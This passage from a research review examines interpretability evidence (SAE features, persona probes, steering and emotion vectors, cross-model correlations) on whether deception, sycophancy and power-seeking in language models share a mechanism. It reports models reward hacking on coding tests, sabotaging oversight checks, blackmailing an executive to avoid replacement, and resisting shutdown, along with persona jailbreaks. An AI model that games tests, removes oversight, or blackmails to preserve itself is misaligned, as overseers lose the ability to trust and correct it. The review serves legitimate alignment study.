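Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, called a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active at any one token. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from ordinary text, without the labelled examples a probe needs. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it.

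Wang and colleagues ran the model on 44 questions before and after each fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They added the direction of each of the top 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while the text stayed coherent. Adding these features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment.

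The strongest feature responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. It distinguished persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with this feature, the model answered like a comically evil character, so they named the feature the "toxic persona". Its activation rose more in the misaligned models than in any of the aligned models fine-tuned on good advice or secure code.

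Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o, without any training, also made the bad advice in the training data more probable. Fine-tuning can therefore make bad advice about cars more likely by activating a character who gives bad advice about everything. The persona view is attractive mainly because it explains why narrow training would have broad effects.

However, different features produced different mixes of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's mix matched that of any single feature. Several characters, or several aspects of one, seem to contribute to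 the misbehaviour, in proportions that depend on the training data.

Power-seeking appears in these results only in extreme forms. When a user offered the steered GPT-4o one wish, it answered with a request for unlimited control over the lives of all people. The main misalignment score counts a desire for more power only if it is malicious or illegal, so it would miss answers that had become more ambitious without being either. Fine-tuning a model for power-seeking, or checking whether misbehaviours correlate across models, tests the connection more directly.

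The results for deception are more detailed, and they fit a single bad character less well. Wang and colleagues also studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on the tests for a coding task. They also examined a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but compared with similar models that hadn't learned to cheat, they did worse on two others:

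- In tool deception, a question requires a tool that the model doesn't have, and the model confidently states an answer anyway.
- In oversight sabotage, the model removes safety checks that get in the way of another objective, such as efficiency.

Deception can therefore increase without the general malice that defines emergent misalignment. The toxic persona feature was somewhat more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat, but steering with it raised only oversight sabotage and the invention of facts, not tool deception. Two other features raised all three behaviors. One is active when a character lies to another, and the other on descriptions of crimes. Some features can thus increase both deception and sabotage, but the one that best accounts for general malice isn't among them. Wang and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary, and none of the three tests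 measures sycophancy.

### Probes built from personas

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested deception and sycophancy together. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same questions in the role of various characters and calculated one vector for each:

v_p = average of the activations over persona p's answers

ṽ_p = v_p − (average of v over all personas)

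The deceptive characters included a cover-up operator, who buries important facts, and a spin doctor. The honest ones included a whistleblower and a fact-checker. The questions concerned omission, such as what to put in a handover note when earlier decisions look bad. For sycophancy, the researchers contrasted characters such as a yes-man and a flatterer with others such as a critic and a skeptic. They then found the principal components of the vectors. For both deception and sycophancy, the first component cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones.

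That separation isn't surprising, because the vectors come from answers that the model wrote when instructed to behave in these ways. Mahadik and Skapars ran a better test by applying the same directions to five deception and five sycophancy datasets that weren't used to build them. The first component classified examples better than chance in both groups without training on labels. As in the studies described earlier, ordinary probes trained on one dataset transferred unevenly to the others.

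To connect the two concepts, the researchers combined 13 harmful characters and 12 harmless ones from both sets and computed the principal components of the whole group. They reduced each activation to its projections on the first three components and trained a probe on those three numbers. For many pairs of datasets, including pairs with one dataset from each concept, this probe transferred better than a probe trained on the full activations. The gains were largest where the full-activation probe had done worst. A deception dataset contains no examples labelled as sycophantic, so if a probe trained on it detects sycophancy, the two concepts must share something along those three components.

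A probe with three inputs might also generalise better simply because it is less able to overfit its training data. Mahadik and Skapars therefore included two controls that make the same kind of reduction without using personas. One projects the activations onto random directions, and the other onto the dataset's principal components. The persona explanation is supported only if the combined axis beats both. However, the improvement they claim in their conclusions is over ordinary probes, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on personas.

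The choice of characters also affects what the combined axis can represent. Whistleblowers and critics tell people things they would rather not hear, while spin doctors and flatterers avoid doing so. The axis may therefore represent candour, much like Glover's direction, which promoted disclosure. That would connect deception and sycophancy, but more narrowly than a common "harmful character" would. It would provide little evidence about power-seeking, which none of the ten datasets covers.

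The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with good transfer within each cluster and poor transfer between them, while the deception datasets formed no clear clusters. Projecting onto the persona components improved transfer between the two sycophancy clusters, as one would expect if the same characters caused both. But three of the five datasets come from a single benchmark, ELEPHANT, so the clusters could partly reflect how the datasets were made. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters correspond to distinct persona states in the model or are an artefact of how they built the axis.

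### Steering sycophancy with roles

These probes only read activations, so they can't show that a character causes sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested for causation by steering with vectors for general roles. Other researchers had extracted those vectors from a model playing each role, without using any examples of sycophancy. The paper compared them with a vector built specifically for sycophancy by contrastive activation addition, from about 2,000 pairs of answers.

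The test questions came from a survey of philosophers. A user states an opinion, and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches it. Kelkar and colleagues measured

log P(answer that agrees with the user) − log P(other answer)

and recorded how far each vector lowered it. On average, the vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. They were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. The model hadn't simply learned to contradict everyone, either. Under the Skeptic and Judge vectors, Qwen still gave the correct answer about all 16 of the true and false factual claims they tried.

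The 98% in Qwen is weaker evidence than it appears, because random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy, by 0.76 on average with a standard deviation of 0.91. The three roles reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that average. Part of the roles' effect, and of the targeted vector's, may therefore come simply from disturbing the model. The Gemma result is stronger evidence despite the lower percentage, because random vectors had little effect there and the roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond their average.

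A role's name is evidently a poor guide to what its vector does. If the vectors carried the traits usually associated with their roles, those for agreeable roles should have made the models more sycophantic. But in Gemma, which agreed with the user 59.7% of the time and so had room to agree more, the vectors for Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator had small and inconsistent effects. Vectors for Scientist and Contrarian reduced sycophancy in both models, but Kelkar and colleagues had to add them in Gemma and subtract them in Qwen. The Qwen result is even harder to explain, because moving a model away from a contrarian character should not make it less agreeable.

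So some roles change how much a model defers to opinions without using the direction found for sycophancy itself. To support the persona view, the same vectors would also have to change deception or power-seeking, neither of which Kelkar and colleagues tested. Their questions also concern opinions, and the earlier evidence from Llama suggests that a model can agree with opinions without accepting false claims, or the reverse.

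### Desperation and calm

An emotion could affect several behaviours without any change of character. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, and recorded the model's activations on these stories to get one vector per emotion. The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When the researchers increased only the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

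In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios; the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

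In a second set of tests, the model faced coding tasks whose requirements it could not meet honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt and was most active when the model considered cheating. Again, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning remained composed, with no visible sign of desperation.

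Blackmailing someone to avoid replacement is an attempt to gain power over them, and passing off a solution that only games the tests is at least close to deception. The two vectors therefore move something like power-seeking and something like deception together, and few of the earlier experiments used a comparable model or were as realistic. The effects of the other emotions are more complicated. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Nervousness thus seems to hold the model back, so unpleasant emotions in general are not the cause.

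Sycophancy appears to follow the opposite pattern. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the same research, associates the "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors with sycophantic behaviour, and "desperate" with blackmail and reward hacking. Suppressing the positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The post describes this steering effect for positive emotions as a group, so the evidence that "calm" alone raises sycophancy is weaker. If "calm" does raise sycophancy, a developer who added it to prevent blackmail would also get more flattery.

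This counts against a single harmful state that causes all three behaviours, but they could still share a variable. The model might represent how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is, with sycophancy becoming more likely at one end of the scale and blackmail at the other. A monitor that read this variable could help detect both, but only if it were set to flag the correct end for each. A probe trained on the variable to detect blackmail would rank sycophantic replies below non-sycophantic ones.

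The word "state" is also a little misleading, because Anthropic found that the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, rather than a lasting mood. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read a desperate email from the executive, and only later reflected the situation of the assistant the model was playing. A monitor would have to distinguish these cases, because a model reading about someone else's desperation doesn't suggest that it will misbehave.

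*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the vectors may not represent emotions. Stories about desperate people also contain deadlines, severe constraints and few remaining options. A vector built from such stories could represent those circumstances instead, and it would still be active in the blackmail scenario, where time is running out. The paper argues that the method can't separate the emotion from the circumstances because they occur together in every story. Separating them would require cases where only one is present, such as a cheerful character with no options left.

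The steering results still show that something in these vectors influences behaviour, whatever it is called, but the objection does affect the explanation. If the vector represents "few options left", blackmail and cheating have a common trigger in the model's circumstances, and explaining them doesn't require an emotional state. The predictions for new cases would also differ, since a model can have few options left when nothing in the conversation is emotional.

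### Whether misaligned models share a direction

Comparisons between fine-tuned models also support the persona view. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models made misaligned with different datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This suggests that many kinds of bad training data may push a model towards the same bad character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the three datasets behind this finding are similar, since all contain requests for advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, with harmful answers. Li and colleagues therefore compared models trained on data in different formats, including the same material rewritten as code. In the rewritten medical data, for instance, the assistant completes a function that returns the bad advice.

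| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
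| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The direction seems to depend on format at least as much as on content. The direction for bad medical advice in conversational form is closer to the one for a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos, also in conversational form, than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. Changing the format also weakened the misalignment by 52.5% on average.

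Li and colleagues then tested the directions causally in the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%. Removing the direction taken from the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

The low cosines do not rule out a shared component. Suppose the medical model's direction is p + 3a and the code model's is p + 3b, where p, a and b are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine between the two directions is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although both contain p. Wang and colleagues' results fit this description. The toxic persona feature was active in all their misaligned models, including those trained on insecure code, but the code models differed most from the rest in their overall pattern of features.

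The ablation is harder to reconcile with a shared component. Removing the code direction, p + 3b, from the medical model should remove a little of p and make the model slightly less misaligned, but its misalignment rate more than tripled. The code direction may include something that had been restraining the medical model. Alternatively, removing almost any direction at that layer might weaken the model's safety training, which a comparison with random directions could test.

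Li and colleagues also argue against an evil persona as the cause. They used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of several hundred prompts was from the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reason that a switch to an evil character should affect all prompts alike. When they instead told four models to be evil in the system prompt, the average correlation on a broader set of prompts was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuning.

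That average combines very different results, since the correlation for prompted models was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. The argument also counts only against a character that the model plays in every context. A model might play a reckless adviser when a question looks like a request for advice and the ordinary assistant otherwise, which would also produce a correlation with distance. The results do rule out a single switch that makes the model behave badly whatever it is asked.

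### Removing a persona and tracing its heads

A direction taken from a misaligned model could be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoided this problem by looking for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote a response under a neutral prompt. It then read the response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations had to come from the descriptions of the speaker.

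Nadaf did this separately for four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51 out of 1, compared with less than 0.001 by chance. Contrasts in writing style overlapped more between domains, at 0.80, but the common persona subspace lay mostly outside the common style subspace. So the untouched model represents a reckless speaker in partly the same way in advice and in code, which answers some of Li and colleagues' objection.

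Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while projecting the persona subspace out of the residual stream. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of equal rank left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and adding a random vector had no such effect. This is the best causal evidence that a persona representation can produce broad misalignment.

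It is less clear what the removal took away. The fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, so the procedure may have removed its ability to represent any bad character, or simply kept the training from working. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about 36%. The remaining misalignment may reach the output by other routes. The experiments use one model, and training it on insecure code produced little misalignment. At most 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with up to 8.0% when the data presented the same code as educational. The causal results are therefore weak evidence about the format that caused trouble for Li and colleagues.

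Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Next, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

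| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to misalignment, although these rates come from only nine prompts. They also function similarly in each model. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. On average, the transplants recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. However, the three models started from the same network and all three datasets consist of advice, so the heads might not recur after training on code.

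Nadaf scored answers for misalignment as a whole, as did Haseeb and Tahir. A model that recommended crimes and one that lied to its user could get the same score, and a model that only flattered people might not count as misaligned at all. A persona that makes a model more misaligned overall might therefore leave its sycophancy unchanged, or even reduce it, since the comically evil character that Wang and colleagues produced has little reason to please anyone.

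## Whether power-seeking belongs with the other two

Few experiments so far have measured power-seeking, which appears to be the least studied of the three concepts. Bajwa and Poesio chose deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes when they compared ways of building probes and steering vectors in October 2026. Most of the evidence on power-seeking comes from steering and mainly concerns what models say about power rather than what they do to get it.

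### What the datasets measure

Some tests measure the preferences a model states. Examples are the one-wish question, which the steered GPT-4o answered by talking about control, and the offer of a Senate seat. Multiple-choice tests use similar questions with a fixed set of answers. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) uses one of these. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B gave the power-seeking answer an average probability of 60%, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B.

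Other data consist of advice about gaining influence. A model that tells a manager how to sideline a rival helps the manager gain power without gaining any itself. It might even give the advice out of sycophancy, because the manager wants to hear it.

The most realistic tests of power-seeking involve actions. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests for it in text-based games (Petrova and Burden, *Pressure Reveals Character*, 2026), and Anthropic's blackmail scenario tests something similar in a simulated company.

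Power-seeking may not be a single behaviour. A model can say that it wants influence because the character it is playing would say so, and never act on it. Conversely, Petrova and Burden argue that a model may endorse human oversight in principle but resist shutdown when its goals are at stake. An agent might also collect passwords and permissions only because they make its task easier. It would need a plan, but it may not internally represent power as something to want, so a vector built from statements of ambition might be unrelated to its actions.

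Power-seeking is also harder to recognise from a single reply than deception or sycophancy. One can often identify a lie by comparing the reply with the information the model has, but whether a request for administrator access counts as power-seeking depends on what the task requires and what the agent later does with that access.

The datasets also overlap with deception. Braun gives an example from a set of questions about using social engineering to reach one's goals. The question asks whether the model would say it will be open about its motives even if this makes its goals harder to achieve, and "No" counts as the manipulative answer. A vector built from such questions could represent ambition, dishonesty or both.

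### Agents that act

No published study appears to have tested a probe on power-seeking actions. The closest work is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which used probes on an agent moving through a grid towards a goal. The probes decoded a rough map of the grid and the agent's plans for several moves ahead. A similar probe might reveal that an agent planned to obtain permissions it didn't need, but someone would still have to recognise that plan as power-seeking.

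Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered an agent's actions and studied five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Power-seeking was not among them. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, then made a steering vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its weight in the probe.

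The agent had tools to run code, search the web, read and write files, and ask the user for help. Adding the autonomy vector at double strength reduced its average number of requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Adding the vector only while the model was writing had no significant effect, so the choice between asking and acting seems to be determined while the model processes the prompt.

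All five vectors mainly affected whether the agent acted on its own or consulted the user. Even the deference vector made it ask less and do more. That may be because Yap's examples of deference include taking instructions literally, which could lead an agent to proceed with the task. Yap concludes that the vectors share a single "agency axis".

Such an axis could contribute to power-seeking, since an agent that takes control of a server without permission acts without asking. But it could also contribute to behavior that isn't power-seeking, such as searching the web without asking. It is also unclear how much the five traits share. The vectors for persistence and risk reduced requests for help without leading the agent to do anything else instead, so part of the common effect may come from disturbing the model. The risk vector failed to redirect the agent even though the probe for risk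 was as accurate as the one for tool use.

### What easy steering shows

In text, power-seeking is easy to steer. Li and Kasneci restricted their main experiments to the three behaviours they considered most steerable, including power-seeking. Adding their steering vector raised the average probability of the power-seeking answer from 32% to 72% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 40% to 54% in Qwen2.5-14B.

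In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared power-seeking with many other behaviours. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from punctuation habits to impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or something neutral. They combined every prompt with 20 questions and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets at layer 15. They also tried telling a model in the prompt to behave that way. GPT-4.1 scored all the answers from 0 to 100.

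Power-seeking, hallucination and sycophancy were among the behaviours for which steering most outperformed prompting. Across all misalignment behaviours, the average score was only slightly higher with steering than with prompting, at 71.3 compared with 69.4, so others in the group must have gained little or scored lower. For public figures, the average score fell from 89.1 with prompting to 51.4 with steering. Bas and Novak infer that behaviours like power-seeking have distinct, coherent representations that are easy to amplify.

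I don't think this follows. A large gain over prompting may only mean that prompting worked badly. Safety training could make a model less likely to act power-hungry when prompted to, but it wouldn't make the model less likely to sound like Marie Curie. Steering might bypass this effect of training. The gain would then reflect how developers trained the model rather than how it represents power.

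A vector that successfully increases power-seeking doesn't have to correspond to one mechanism. As with praise and agreement, it can combine directions for several mechanisms and activate all of them. It might make a model more ambitious, more willing to manipulate people and more likely to say "yes" to offers, each of which would raise the model's power-seeking score.

The steered answers were also much less coherent and relevant than the prompted ones. Their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and their relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all 50 behaviours, so the figures for power-seeking alone may be better or worse. Low relevance is a particular problem for power-seeking because if a user asks for a recipe and the steered model talks about domination, the answer may score highly even though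 the vector has only changed the subject.

Torop and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on steered text. They plotted activations for sentences with and without power-seeking in Llama 3.1 8B, and report that the queries and values of attention heads separate concepts better than the heads' outputs do. The model can therefore distinguish the two kinds of sentence, but it could do so by detecting power as a topic, without that information affecting its behaviour.

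A more demanding test is whether a vector works reliably across prompts. Braun tests this on questions with two possible answers, using the same kind of log-probability difference as Kelkar and colleagues, here between the answer that matches the behaviour and the other one. Suppose a vector raises this difference by 3 on 70% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Its average effect of +1.8 looks like a success, even though it makes the matching answer relatively less likely on 30% of questions.

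Braun studied 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. If a label covers several behaviours, their differences may point in different directions, and the average will fit none of them well. Steering may also be unreliable because the model prefers "A" to "B" whatever the question, so unreliability alone doesn't prove that a label covers several behaviours. A power-seeking vector that worked reliably on stated wishes, advice and actions would be better evidence of a unified representation than a high average effect on one of them.

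Braun also found that steering worked better where the positive and negative activations were more clearly separated. Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045), probably because they measured the gap between the two groups' averages but not the spread within each group. Even with a large gap, the groups can overlap if the activations within each vary widely enough.

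Vectors that point in different directions may also act on the same mechanism. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared several methods of steering refusal and found that they used functionally interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. The steering mostly changed what attention heads passed on and depended little on changing where they attended. Holding the attention scores fixed reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. If power-seeking works similarly, a low cosine similarity between a vector built from wishes and one built from advice would not show that there are two mechanisms.

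### Power-seeking without malice

An independent researcher tried to separate power-seeking from general misalignment by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character scheming at work, with overtly malicious examples filtered out. The researcher then gave the model planning and decision-making tasks in five areas, including a gaming guild, resource allocation and shutdown scenarios. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking and separately for overt misalignment.

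The fine-tuned model averaged 54.4 for power-seeking and 46.4 for misalignment. The researcher concluded that these are distinct traits and that developers should test for them separately.

It makes sense to test for power-seeking and misalignment separately, since a model can gain influence without doing anything malicious or illegal. But the 8-point gap between the scores is poor evidence that they are separate traits, because the scores come from different rubrics, and a 54 on one doesn't necessarily indicate a stronger tendency than a 46 on the other. Comparing the trained model with the original, which scored low on both, is more informative. Training the model to seek power also made it considerably more misaligned, as one would expect if the two had a common cause.

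The filtering could also explain the gap. If the training examples show scheming without open malice, a model with a single mechanism for both could still learn to express it in less obviously malicious ways. The order of the scores also varied, with misalignment scoring higher than power-seeking in resource allocation (about 53 to 46, if each area counts equally towards the average). Showing that the two traits are separate would require a double dissociation, which would include making a model malicious without making it more ambitious.

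The researcher also built steering vectors for two layers by subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's. Adding them to the original model at normal strength did little. At three and five times that strength, power-seeking rose, often without a proportional rise in misalignment. At the highest strength, an answer might begin in the voice of a fair and generous leader, then describe how to control the narrative and silence critics.

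That answer is deceptive as well as power-seeking. The Machiavellian character gains influence partly by managing what other people believe, so a model trained on the data learns both behaviours together. The experiment therefore can't show whether power-seeking and deception share a mechanism.

### Side effects on other behaviours

If two behaviours share a mechanism, steering one should usually affect the other. Researchers could look for such effects to test whether power-seeking shares a mechanism with deception and sycophancy. But steering often changes behaviours that have little to do with its target.

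In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to suppress refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then tested many other behaviours, including sycophancy but not power-seeking. Reasoning hardly changed. Social behaviours, the group that includes sycophancy, were the most vulnerable, and suppressing refusals consistently made them worse.

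The researchers summarise the side effects of a vector as

entanglement = √(average of (y_steered − y)²)

where y is the score on an untargeted test before steering. Squaring the changes means that a rise in sycophancy counts the same as a fall, so this number can't show whether two behaviours move together. The individual results suggest that they often don't. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political views to the left and another's to the right. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods of reducing invented facts had opposite effects on how often the model contradicted the text it had been given. These side effects therefore depend on the model and the method as well as the behaviour.

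Siu and colleagues make no claim to have found the mechanism, but suggest that models may fit more features into their activations than there are dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap. Suppose u and v are directions of length 1 for two separate features. Adding αu to an activation changes its component along v by

α cos(u, v)

If the cosine between u and v is 0.1, a push of 20 along u is also a push of 2 along v. If v affects sycophancy, steering with u will too, even though the two features have separate mechanisms.

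Li and Kasneci found that many vectors, including those for power-seeking and corrigibility, had the side effect of making models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Corrigibility, which involves accepting correction, is close to the opposite of power-seeking, so a shared motive would be an odd explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors for sycophancy and even conciseness also weakened refusals.

The drop in refusals came from a component of each vector that the researchers could largely separate from the vector's intended effect. When they removed this component, the models refused harmful requests at least about as often as before steering, and still mostly showed the intended behaviour. The separation is especially clear for the sycophancy vector, which weakened refusals while raising the sycophancy score by only about 0.05 on a 10-point scale. The model's greater willingness to comply is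 therefore very unlikely to have come from increased sycophancy.

The power-seeking and sycophancy vectors affect refusal in similar ways, but this is weak evidence that the two behaviours share a mechanism, because the vector for giving short answers has a similar effect. More likely, refusal is easy to disturb, and many vectors disturb it in similar ways. The components responsible also weren't identical. For the power-seeking, corrigibility and self-awareness vectors, the cosines between these components ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, and the power-seeking component tended to be the most distinct.

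A vector can also change behaviours that resemble its target, but how much depends on how researchers build it. Ayyub and Strand tested this in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, using Qwen3-14B and seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risks from advanced AI. They chose some vectors for their effect on activations in a later layer, without contrasting examples of a behaviour. These vectors transferred between evaluations better than contrastive vectors did. They also had stronger effects on the evaluation they were built for, so they may have transferred better partly because their effects were stronger in general.

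### Correlations between models

Petrova and Burden looked for connections between behaviours by comparing models. They gave 24 models 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, many with several rounds of pressure. In one scenario, a user wants help presenting a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past success at raising money when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and in a sample of 50 its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters.

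The researchers then calculated the principal components of the models' scores. The first explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%, so models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others. Petrova and Burden compare this to the general factor in human intelligence. The loading of a behaviour is its correlation with the first component, and the square of the loading is the share of the differences in that behaviour's scores that the component explains:

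| Behaviour tested | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Deception | 0.955 | 91% |
| Sycophancy | 0.885 | 78% |
| Power-seeking | 0.737 | 54% |
| Lying by omission | 0.689 | 47% |
| Sandbagging | 0.232 | 5% |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

Power-seeking follows the common pattern, though less closely than sycophancy and most forms of deception. That doesn't clearly make it a separate case, because lying by omission, a form of deception, has an even lower loading. Sandbagging has a much lower one, but nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on it, so there were few differences to explain.

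Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.113). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less self-preserving, but their scoring suggests the opposite. In their example, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed, and a model that wants to keep the switch scores 5. The negative loading would then mean that models with better overall scores were slightly less willing to accept shutdown. However, the loading is too small to interpret with only 24 models, since a correlation would have to be about 0.4 in either direction to reach the usual standard of significance. The result does suggest that self-preservation and power-seeking may not be one disposition, although people often expect an AI that wants power to resist shutdown too.

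The common factor doesn't reveal what happens inside any of the models. Suppose each model has separate mechanisms for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, but some developers work harder than others on reducing all three. A model's score on each behaviour would then be

score = g + e

where g is the effect of the developer's overall effort and e is specific to that behaviour. If g and the e's are independent and vary equally between models, any two scores will have a correlation of 0.5. The average correlation that Petrova and Burden found was 0.54. They acknowledge that similar training across objectives could explain their result. General capability may contribute as well, because in the 19 models with a capability score, it had a correlation of 0.72 with the common factor.

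A shared mechanism could also exist without producing any correlation. If deception and power-seeking depended on the same mechanism, and it was equally strong in all 24 models, it would contribute nothing to the differences between their scores. Those differences would have other causes, which might not affect deception and power-seeking in the same way.

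## What successful and failed transfer can show

Comparing models reveals little about what happens inside any one of them, so the evidence for the four views comes mostly from transfer within a model. It is not safe to infer one mechanism from good transfer or several from poor transfer, although both inferences are common. A small invented example shows how each can fail.

Suppose that activations have three entries. Deceptive and honest replies differ in their average activations, and within each group every entry also varies randomly and independently, following a bell curve with a variance of 1. The probe w is the difference of means in context A, and δ is the difference of means in the test context. Then

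d′ = w·δ / ‖w‖

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

The second formula is the one given earlier, with d′ instead of s for the gap between the groups' average scores in units of the noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the formula in reverse to compute d′ from AUROC, because d′ still separates good probes from very good ones when every AUROC is close to 1.

In the table, the second entry matters only in context A and the third only in context B. The joint probe uses the average of the two differences.

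| What the first entry represents | Difference in A | Difference in B | Probe from A, tested on A | Probe from A, tested on B | Joint probe, tested on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak cause of deception in both contexts | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | 0.987 | 0.588 | 0.951 |
| Nothing relevant | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | 0.983 | 0.500 | 0.933 |
| Role-play, which accompanies deception in both datasets | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.985 |

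Transfer depends on how large the common part of the difference is, whatever that part represents. Transfer is 0.588 with a weak common cause and 0.978 with a strong confound, so ranking these pairs of contexts by transfer would wrongly put the confounded pair above the pair with a common cause.

### When a probe misses what two contexts share

When the common cause is weak, the probe from A fails in B because it gives the second entry three times as much weight as the first, and the second entry contributes only noise in B. A probe that used only the first entry would score 0.760 in both contexts. The first probe's score of 0.588 in B is also hard to tell from chance. It would be two standard errors above 0.5 only with about 90 replies of each kind, and some of the deception datasets are smaller than that.

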